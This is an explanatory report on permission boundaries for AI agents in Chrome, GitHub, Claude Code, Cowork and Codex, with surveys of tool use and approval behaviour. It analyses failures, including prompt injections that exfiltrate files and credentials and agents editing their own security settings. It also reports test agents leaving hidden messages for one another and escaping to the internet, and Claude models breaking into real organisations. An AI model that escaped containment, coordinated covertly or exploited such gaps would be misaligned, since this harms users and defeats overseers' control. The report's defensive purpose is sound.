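Two later statements from Google don't mention whether Chrome now enforces a separate read-only set. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported in April that the team was tuning its defences on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, described the critic and the limits on sites again in August.

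The August post describes new controls for companies. Data loss rules that already covered risky actions by employees now also cover their agents, and can block transfers of sensitive data to public AI models. The browsing history marks pages that the agent opened in the background. An agent can access only data that its employee is allowed to access. This last limit is weak, because Alice's assistant could still have all of her permissions when its task needs only a few.

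The source code shows how Google can introduce such limits gradually. According to a copy on GitCode, Chrome first checks where the agent is going. It allows moves within the same origin or to sites on a fixed list, blocks moves to sites on another fixed list without asking the user, and sends all other moves for a further check. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a switch for confirming moves to new origins. The switch has a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser asks a server whether to allow the move but only records the answer. The code doesn't show which settings a given user has, so Alice should assume that the agent can read everything on the pages it opens.

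### GitHub's queue of proposed changes

A click in a browser takes effect immediately, but in GitHub Agentic Workflows the agent only requests changes, and other software makes them after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes this design, which builds on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a repository. Everything in an ordinary Actions job shares the same access and secrets, which is convenient for predictable scripts but dangerous when an agent reads messages from strangers.

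Suppose Alice's team wants an agent to investigate each new bug report. A run goes like this:

1. Before the first run, somebody on the team writes the workflow, which states what the agent may read and which kinds of change it may request. A compiler turns this into a job with fixed permissions.
2. The agent starts in its own container, behind a firewall. A separate proxy holds the key for the AI model, and a separate gateway holds the passwords for other tools. The agent can see much of the surrounding machine's file system, but mostly as read-only, and empty folders cover selected parts of it.
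3. The agent reads the bug report and the code through a read-only connection to GitHub. When it wants to post a comment or propose a patch, it calls another tool that only adds the request to a queue.
4. The agent exits.
5. Ordinary code goes through the queue. It discards kinds of change that the workflow doesn't allow and any above the permitted number, cleans up the text (for example by removing web addresses), and removes secrets.
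6. Separate jobs carry out what is left. The job that opens an issue, for instance, has permission to write issues, which the agent never had.

GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. This assumption covers a model with bad goals as well as a hijacked one. The filters also examine the agent's requests only after it has stopped running, so the agent can't see which ones failed and rephrase them, as Chrome's planner can after a veto.

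GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives the default limits for each run. These are some of them:

| Kind of change | Most per run |
|---|---|
| Open an issue, post a comment or open a pull request | 1 of each |
| Request reviewers | 3 |
| Add labels | 5 calls |
| Comment on particular lines of code | 10 |
| Close pull requests without merging them | 10 |
| Create security alerts about the code | unlimited |
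| Merge a pull request | 1 (experimental) |

The team chooses which kinds of action to allow and can change many of the limits. If it chooses none, GitHub allows one new issue. The limits stop an agent from flooding a project with comments but do much less to prevent leaks. One issue's body can hold 65,000 characters, enough for about 1,500 cryptographic keys at six bits per character. The filter can remove only secrets it recognises, so it matters more that the keys were never in the agent's container.

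Once a queued request passes the filters, it can add a comment or label, or close an issue, without a person reviewing it. Pull requests are also opened automatically, though their code normally waits until somebody merges it. The experimental merge option can remove that wait, subject to policy checks. A team that wants to see everything first can use a staged mode, which produces previews and changes nothing. If a later step fails in a normal run, GitHub doesn't undo the steps that have already succeeded.

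Some permitted changes trigger other software. A workflow can let the agent start up to three other workflows, assign an issue to GitHub's own coding agent, or approve a workflow run that was waiting for approval. A team that turns on the last option lets the agent make a decision that GitHub had reserved for a person. Even a comment can trigger other software. In Alice's team, a bot merges code when a comment contains the word "approved".

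GitHub also makes two exceptions to its rule that the agent's part of the workflow gets only read permissions. One lets the workflow use the Copilot models at the organisation's expense. The other lets it request a short-lived token that identifies it to a cloud provider such as Amazon. The token can't change the repository, so GitHub doesn't require it to go through the queue. But the cloud provider decides what the token allows, so a workflow that can only read on GitHub may still be able to change the company's servers.

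The filters check only the form of a change, not whether it is good. If the agent proposes a patch with a subtle flaw, only the person who reviews the pull request can stop it. GitHub's design at least gives that person a finished proposal to review before the code changes.

### Claude Code's sandbox and Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Code works on the developer's own computer, where waiting for a queue would be tedious. Users also found its original requests for approval tedious and soon paid less attention to them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, commands can read files and can write within the *workspace*, the folder that holds the project, but they have no network access by default. The agent can run most commands there without asking, and requests for approval fell by 84%.

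The sandbox lets the agent read widely but change little, and this relies on the network staying closed. Once Alice allows a connection, the broad read access becomes a risk because the sandbox's rules, unlike label rules, don't tighten when the agent reads secrets.

A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command to run without them. In "auto mode", a model makes these decisions instead of the user, and it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid something outright apply in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips permission checks.

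Cowork is for people who aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. It put the agent in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The agent can see only two folders on the real computer, the one the user selects and one with Claude's settings. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session that can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. Two of the six isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control of that system.

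In the first version, the *agent loop*, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine. No component outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop out, so that only the code the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine.

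Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. This is reasonable for code, but Anthropic also moved local *MCP servers*, programs that give an agent extra tools through a common protocol, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates kept breaking them, and some needed databases on the real computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do, and a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

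Users can share a folder with Cowork in three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Alice might share her signed contracts as read-only and her drafts as read-write. The mode without deletion guards against the most common kind of accident, deleting a file. It protects less well against malice, since an agent that can overwrite a file may be able to erase its contents. All three modes depend on Cowork correctly identifying where a file is. A shared folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere, so Cowork has to follow the link before checking whether the agent may have the file.

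Companies quickly noticed that the virtual machine, which keeps the agent from seeing the rest of the computer, also hides the agent from their security software. Many of them run *endpoint detection and response* software, which watches programs and files on every computer for signs of an attack. That software runs on the real computer, where the whole virtual machine appears as a single opaque process.

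Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators collect logs of what happened, which it concedes is not the same as watching live. A company that suspects its agents of bad goals may therefore learn of an attempt to break out only afterwards. GitHub instead records activity at the boundaries. The firewall logs each network connection, the proxy logs requests to the model, and the gateway logs calls to tools. GitHub also records some sensitive actions within the agent's container. In both products, the designers had to plan for the observer's access as well as the agent's.

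### Codex's modes and profiles

OpenAI makes the division between limits and exceptions unusually explicit. A sandbox determines what Codex's commands can technically do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting, as OpenAI explains in its security documentation. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, lists three modes, which also apply to ChatGPT's desktop app:

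| Mode | Files it can edit without approval | Internet access | Who reviews requests for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | the workspace | after approval | the user |
| Auto-review | the workspace | after approval | an automatic reviewer |
| Full access | any file on the computer | yes | nobody |

Only the first mode is available from the start. Users have to enable the others in the desktop app's settings, and an organisation can forbid them. Auto-review changes who decides on exceptions but keeps the sandbox's limits the same. The reviewer's mistakes therefore matter only for actions that would cross those limits, which are a minority. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

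Permission profiles, still in beta in mid-2026, give finer control. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes them as sets of rules that mark each folder or file as "read", "write" or "deny". A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and if two are equally specific, "deny" overrides "write" and "write" overrides "read". Alice could let Codex edit her project but only read the project's documentation, and block it from opening files whose names end in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. Another set of rules lists the internet domains that commands may contact.

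The built-in profile for editing a workspace keeps some of the workspace's folders read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings for the project and the records of the version-control program Git. Protecting the settings helps keep the last column of Alice's matrix closed to the agent.

Codex's read-only profile restricts less than its name suggests, because profiles govern only the commands that Codex runs on the computer. Connected apps, MCP servers and browser control have separate settings, so Alice could pick the read-only profile and still have an agent that sends email through a connected account. Complete mediation requires her to set all of these controls, even if each works perfectly.

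Restricting an agent to a folder also doesn't restrict what the files in it do later. An agent can write a script or add a step to the program's build instructions. If Alice later runs either one, it runs outside the sandbox with her permissions. OpenAI warns that such files are sensitive for this reason, and the same problem affects any tool that lets an agent write code that people will run. Alice can read the changes first or run the project in her own sandbox, but in its default mode Codex can edit most of these files without asking her.

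## What people let agents do: tool surveys and approval records

A boundary protects Alice only while she keeps it, and she can weaken it by sharing her whole home folder, connecting her mailbox, or telling the agent to stop asking for approval. Records of which tools people install and which requests they approve give some idea of how often users do this, though most of these records come from programmers.

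### Tools that read and tools that act

Many developers publish MCP servers openly, so a researcher can count the tools they offer. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Out of 73,338 candidates, Stein kept 19,388 that a language model confirmed were real servers with clearly described tools. These servers had 177,436 tools in total.

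The model also sorted the tools by what they do directly. People with graduate training in machine learning labelled samples independently and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Class | Examples | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | search the internet, query a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | calculate, plan, keep notes | 13.4% | 3.3% |
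| Action | edit files, send email, click in a browser | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read, but tools that act account for about twice as many downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove most of the increase.

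A blog post about the study, the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24% instead of 27%, but the rise is large either way. Neither version explains the difference. The post probably uses an earlier run of the data, since several of its figures stop at January 2026 while the paper's continue to February. The post also gives 46 as the number of servers able to make payments in January 2025, while the paper gives 47.

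### What a download doesn't show

Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts from the main JavaScript and Python package registries. A download shows that a person or an automated system installed a server, but not that an agent ever called one of its tools. The counts also miss servers that run remotely, including most of the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

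Nobody records downloads of individual tools, so the study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If Alice installs a browser server with 5 tools that read pages and 15 that click and type, she adds 5 uses to the perception total and 15 to the action total, even if her assistant only ever reads. This method also gives popular servers a large influence on the result. On the JavaScript registry, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably shift the totals.

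General-purpose tools blur the classes further. Code execution is classed as action even if the code only counts the lines in a file. A database query is classed as perception, but a query tool that passes on any command the model writes may be able to delete a table. Internet search is also classed as perception, though it sends the query to whoever runs the search engine. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and Stein expects tool counts to become less and less informative if this continues.

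The 65% is therefore a weak measure of what agents do, but a better one of what people make possible. Someone who installs a code execution tool to analyse a spreadsheet has given the agent a way to change things, even if the agent never uses it that way, unless a sandbox or a restricted account limits the tool.

*Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, covers far more tools, with 696,291 from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories. Cohere collected them in May 2026 to study automation. It used a language model to judge whether each tool can carry out a whole task from O\*NET, a US database of what every occupation involves, and found that only 2.6% can.

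That figure doesn't contradict Stein's, because a tool can change a great deal without completing a task from the database. O\*NET lists "maintain configuration control" as one task, and Cohere found dozens of tools that each do a small part of it. Stein would count a tool that edits a configuration file as an action tool, but it would fail Cohere's test. Cohere also has no data on downloads, so it can't show whether use is shifting towards action.

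Software work dominates in both studies, and neither covers the unpublished tools that companies build for themselves. Cohere also finds that, across 65 occupations, existing tools match what experts consider technically feasible but are unrelated to what workers said they wanted automated.

### Tools that call themselves read-only

A developer can declare in MCP itself that a tool only reads. The protocol has four optional *annotations*, which state whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a developer leaves them out, the application is supposed to assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

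The protocol doesn't check that annotations are true. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, calls them hints and says, "They aren't enforcement." A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Applications must therefore not rely on annotations from untrusted servers, and anyone who needs a guarantee should use a sandbox or network controls. For Alice's repository, a read-only access token would also work, because GitHub's servers would then reject any change, however the tool was annotated.

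Many developers don't annotate their tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, asked every server they could reach in the official MCP registry to list its tools. Of the 98,291 tools listed, 26% had no annotations. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which used a standard template and supplied 45% of the tools. In a smaller sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

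Applications mostly ignore MCP tool annotations, such as the one that marks a tool read-only. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. In 32 of them, the call goes ahead with no approval step. Seven ask the user, one leaves the decision to a language model, and one, the command-line version of Codex, decides from the annotations. Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, is among the seven that ask, but it skips the question for tools marked read-only, so a tool falsely marked that way avoids a check it would have faced with no annotation.

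Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of servers' destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Some of the rest require the model to set a "confirm" option, which a hijacked model can do by itself. In tests where planted instructions told models to delete a note but didn't mention the option, models set it correctly in 127 of 169 deletion attempts.

Applications could prevent most unapproved runs of destructive tools by asking for approval before running any tool that isn't declared harmless. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in their set. By default, 61% of the pairs let the tool run without approval, and the new rule would cut this to 5%. The remaining cases involve destructive tools that are declared harmless. The rule would also make applications ask for approval much more often. Among tools that only looked destructive, the share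 that trigger a request would rise from 33% to 83%.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

We can't conclude from a high approval rate that nobody reads the requests. Most requests are harmless, so an attentive user would approve most of them too. Suppose Alice gets 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous, and refuses 70 harmless ones because she wants something done differently. Her approval rate is 92.9% if she catches the dangerous request and 93.0% if she misses it.

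Anthropic paid for an experiment to measure whether people notice a dangerous request, using 1,053 professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

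This is much better evidence than the 93%, though it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer with a live database at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was about to replace these requests with auto mode. The reviewing model in that mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

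*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, reports that participants became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review under pressure. It therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens or understood them.

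Even an attentive user can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, and the user would have to open the file to see that code.

People do refuse when they have something meaningful to judge, such as a plan that describes what the agent is trying to do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans are more often wrong or not what the user had in mind, but the rejections do show that users don't approve everything.

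### Fewer requests, and later ones

One remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut requests by 84%, which would reduce a session with 60 requests to about 10. If the testers' results carry over, this would keep Alice near the 17% end of the range instead of the 5% end, but even 17% is poor. The sandbox's limits help her more because they apply whether or not she is paying attention.

Users also reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic's records show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary on the personal site jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from 20% to over 40% of sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic notes, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (*measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026), that some of these users may always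 have wanted the agent to have more independence and only later changed the default.

Interrupting an agent is a form of supervision, and perhaps a better use of an expert's time than approving each step. It works well when the agent goes wrong slowly, but it doesn't help with a single command that deletes a database or sends a file, because the harm is done before anyone can react. Alice also has to be watching, which becomes harder as sessions get longer or as she runs several agents at once.

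In June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which are nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

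### Where the line has moved

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so most Claude Code users who keep the default will no longer decide on each change themselves. Given the experiment, this is probably safer than what most of them were doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that it may be a step back for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

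The product still distinguishes reading from changing, but what matters most in practice now is whether an action is easy to undo. In auto mode, tools that can't change anything run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because version control lets the user inspect them later. The reviewing model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Strict read-only access looks much less popular. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode for agents, according to Model Context Protocol. Some of the others may never have heard of it, so the figure doesn't measure how many people considered the mode and rejected it. Together with the downloads and the permission rules, though, it suggests that few people will keep an agent from changing things if that stops it from finishing the job. People seem more willing to keep a limit that doesn't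 get in the way of their work, such as a sandbox around the project folder.

A person's approval is therefore a weak defence against a planner with bad goals, because the planner can choose when to ask. It could make fifty harmless requests before a dangerous one, and after fifty requests the testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty.

Programmers are also an unusually favourable case, since they can restore an earlier version of a file. Other uses are growing quickly. Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them were for cryptocurrency, where transfers usually can't be reversed.

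## Reported failures and the security principle each one broke

People grant agents broad permissions and approve most requests, and some agents have done things that nobody wanted. Case reports usually show which limit should have stopped them. In some cases the limit was missing, in others somebody had specified it wrongly so that it allowed the harmful action, and in others an attacker or the agent itself defeated it. A company can add a missing limit or correct a bad one without knowing the agent's goals, but a defeated limit casts doubt on the software that enforces it.

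### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several coding tools, and names the security principles that each attack violated. The principles named in its summary table differ slightly from those named in its descriptions of the attacks.

| Principle | Attacks, by the paper's table | Attacks, by its descriptions | Example |
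|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 | ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, copied a user's personal details from one site to an attacker's page |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | Devin, a coding agent, had a testing tool that could put all its files online |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without checking it for control codes |
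| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own security settings |
| Allowing for human error ("human weak link") | 2 | 1 | an agent fell for a trick that criminals use on people |

The descriptions add least privilege for an attack on ChatGPT's memory, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for an attack on the code editor Cursor. They omit human error for Operator. The order of the principles is the same with or without these differences.

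All eleven attacks broke the information flow principle, but this result is less informative than it looks because they all use prompt injection, which by definition lets untrusted text influence a decision it shouldn't. Ten of them also come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so they partly reflect what he looked for. Leaks are still a large part of the problem, since nine of the attacks could send private data to an outsider. The other two ran an outsider's commands on the user's computer.

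The count for human error is probably too low. The attack on Cursor worked only if a developer had turned off some or all approval requests, and the one on Copilot needed the user to click a link. The paper doesn't list human error for either attack, though it does for the trick in the table's last row, where the victim was an agent.

Least privilege and tamper resistance point more directly to something a developer could change. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. Amp's settings included the list of commands it could run without asking, so an injected instruction could extend the list. This is equivalent to leaving the last column of Alice's matrix unrestricted. In ChatGPT's Mac app, an attacker's text could get into the stored memories and make the app send the attacker all the user's later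 conversations.

In most of the eleven cases, the boundary was missing. Nothing protected Amp's settings or limited what Operator could carry between sites. In a few, the boundary had a gap, such as Claude Code's exempted command. None of the attackers had to break a sandbox or an operating system, so ordinary rules, properly enforced, might have stopped many of these attacks. But we can learn little from these cases about how well such rules would withstand an agent trying to break them.

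The paper argues for its remedies case by case but doesn't test them on the products. It also concedes that several of the rules would be hard to write. Nobody can list every safe web address for Copilot, and the folders Cursor needs depend on the task. For Operator, the paper advises against asking the user to confirm every new page, because many users lack the expertise or patience to judge them.

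### A rule that checked the address but not the account

Claude Cowork's virtual machine allows connections only to approved internet addresses. These have to include Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic learned from an outside report that this access was enough to get a user's files out.

In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy at the boundary allowed the upload because the destination address was approved.

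The proxy enforced its rule correctly, so the fault lay in how the boundary was specified. Approving an address permits everything that anyone can do there, with any account. In the access matrix, the user's account and everybody else's shared a single column. As in the confused deputy problem, the proxy checked a name but not whose authority lay behind the request. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a grant of every function the address offers.

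Label rules could have had the same gap. If the system had recorded the recipient as "Anthropic", the permitted flow rule would probably have allowed the upload, because Anthropic already receives the user's files whenever the model reads them. The trusted action rule would have blocked the upload, but only if the system had labelled a file in the user's own folder as untrusted.

Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that passes on only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program.

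### A harmful instruction from the right person

In the other case, the instruction came from the user. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

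Most of the defences in earlier sections let this through, because they depend on who gave the instruction:

- Training a model to ignore commands in web pages and emails doesn't help, because the user typed this one.
- The trusted action rule allows the call, because the context contains only the user's request.
- A second model that compares each action with the request, as Chrome's critic does, finds that they match.
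- A request for approval goes to the person who has just been deceived.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. A limit in the agent's environment would have stopped the theft regardless of what the employee and the model intended or believed. For example, the sandbox could have blocked connections to unknown addresses or kept the folder with the credentials out of reach. The permitted flow rule would also have stopped the theft if the credentials had carried a label, because the outsider wasn't an authorised reader.

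"Only an environmental limit could have helped" means that no other defense would have been reliable. The employee might have read the prompt more carefully, and a model could refuse to send credentials to a stranger whoever asks, but neither defense is reliable. Claude completed the theft in 24 of the 25 runs. Those runs tested a single prompt, and its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The exercise also doesn't show how often employees would fall for such an email.

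Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Checks that start too late or stop too early

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access for permission, including during start-up, as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that broke this requirement. The program processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's project could run code before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the files.

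A boundary can also fail after the agent has finished. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that in four coding tools, trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran files the agent had been allowed to write.

### When the companies' own tests leaked

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, some boundaries were missing and the agents broke through others. OpenAI had cut its test agents off from the internet and from one another, but let them install software through a shared package service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies incomplete mediation as one failure, because the service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. Separate runs could also write to the service, and the agents used it as a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When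 agents first did this in May, they didn't have to hack anything, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service. In early July OpenAI withdrew those credentials from new runs and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, but within days the agents had found another way to leave messages there. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the service. The paper concludes that the containment was incomplete, which leaves open whether stronger enforcement can hold against such agents.

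The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had got into the systems of real organisations, three in all. The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target, and the prompt said that there was no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment.

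*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which defeated a boundary, from Anthropic's models, which found a live connection that nobody had intended. OpenAI needed a stronger boundary, while Anthropic and its partner needed to check that theirs existed, for instance by testing every route to the internet before the first run.

The prompt's false statement that Claude couldn't reach real systems probably made things worse, because it led Claude to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In one run Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. That may be right for a model that follows its instructions, but a prompt doesn't stop a model with bad goals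 from using an open connection.

In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that no agent had to escape a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

### What case reports can't show

Most of the eleven attacks are prompt injections, but prompt injection may not be the most common cause of failure in practice. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and attributes 82 to untrusted instructions, more than to any other cause. However, of the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections.

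Those two are probably an undercount, because an injection can be much harder to notice afterwards than a deleted database. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result makes an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

Many failures are never reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it, and get the record to a person who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report and count it as in scope. If each filter let through half of the cases, one in 64 would get in. Detection alone can remove many cases. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

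Boundaries that hold leave even less of a record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), another collection of public reports, warns that people seldom report controls that work, so its counts can't measure how effective any control is. Suppose agents or attackers test a boundary $N$ times, it fails with probability $q$, and a fraction $r$ of the failures become public. The expected number of reports is

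$$N \cdot q \cdot r.$$

Ten reports with $r = 10\%$ suggest about 100 failures. The same ten reports could come from 1,000 attempts, in which case the boundary failed one time in ten and is nearly useless, or from ten million, in which case it failed one time in 100,000.

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Claude broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the rate at which a boundary fails under attack, because in many of the other runs the connection may have been properly closed, or Claude may never have looked for a way out. The six also exclude any runs in which Claude got out but didn't go on to break into anything.

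Nor can case reports show how failures depend on a model's ability. For a model of ability $a$, the chance of a breach is

$$P(\text{breach}) = t(a) \cdot s(a),$$

where $t$ is the chance that the model tries something it shouldn't and $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Greater ability could push the two in opposite directions. Anthropic says that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A list of breaches gives neither $t$ nor $s$, because it omits the attempts that failed.

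In three incidents in Anthropic's tests, the models responded differently to signs that they were acting on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in. These incidents are weak evidence that newer models behave better, because each model had a different task and came across different evidence. Anthropic itself cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) says that Anthropic's report doesn't establish how the models compare, and that neither that report nor OpenAI's establishes how often such failures would recur.

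To find out, researchers would have to give several models the same tasks behind the same boundary and record every attempt to cross it, whether it was stopped or got through.

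## Whether the enforcing software can withstand a highly capable agent

Even if every model in such an experiment failed to get through, the next model might succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the strong form of this objection, that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit a weakness in whatever confines it. OpenAI's agents have already done this once, reaching the internet through flaws in a shared package service.

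The boundary has to hold every time, and the agent has to get through only once. Suppose the trusted computing base contains $n$ exploitable flaws and the agent finds each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 100 flaws and $p = 1\%$, this chance is 63%. With five flaws it is 5%. If a better model raises $p$ to 10%, the chance rises to 41% with five flaws and to near certainty with 100. Real flaws aren't independent, but the chance still rises with both $p$ and $n$. Greater ability raises $p$, so defenders have to lower $n$, and only $n = 0$ is safe at every level of ability.

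### More flaws found than fixed

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities grew very quickly in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic by early November, or roughly 0.5% of the year's total. This implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 100,000, compared with fewer than 50,000 in all of 2025.

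Software didn't necessarily get worse. Many of the flaws were probably there for years before anyone looked hard enough to find them, which is what we would expect if the objection is right. But a recorded flaw isn't always useful to an attacker. Of the 442 flaws, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited.

Vulnerabilities are being fixed more slowly than they are found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck's analysis of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its strongest models. By 2 November the programme had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, and Garrity counts 5,276 of those as real and distinct. Only 217 were marked as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but not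 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 known patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, compared with about 4% on Garrity's count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's harsh tone.

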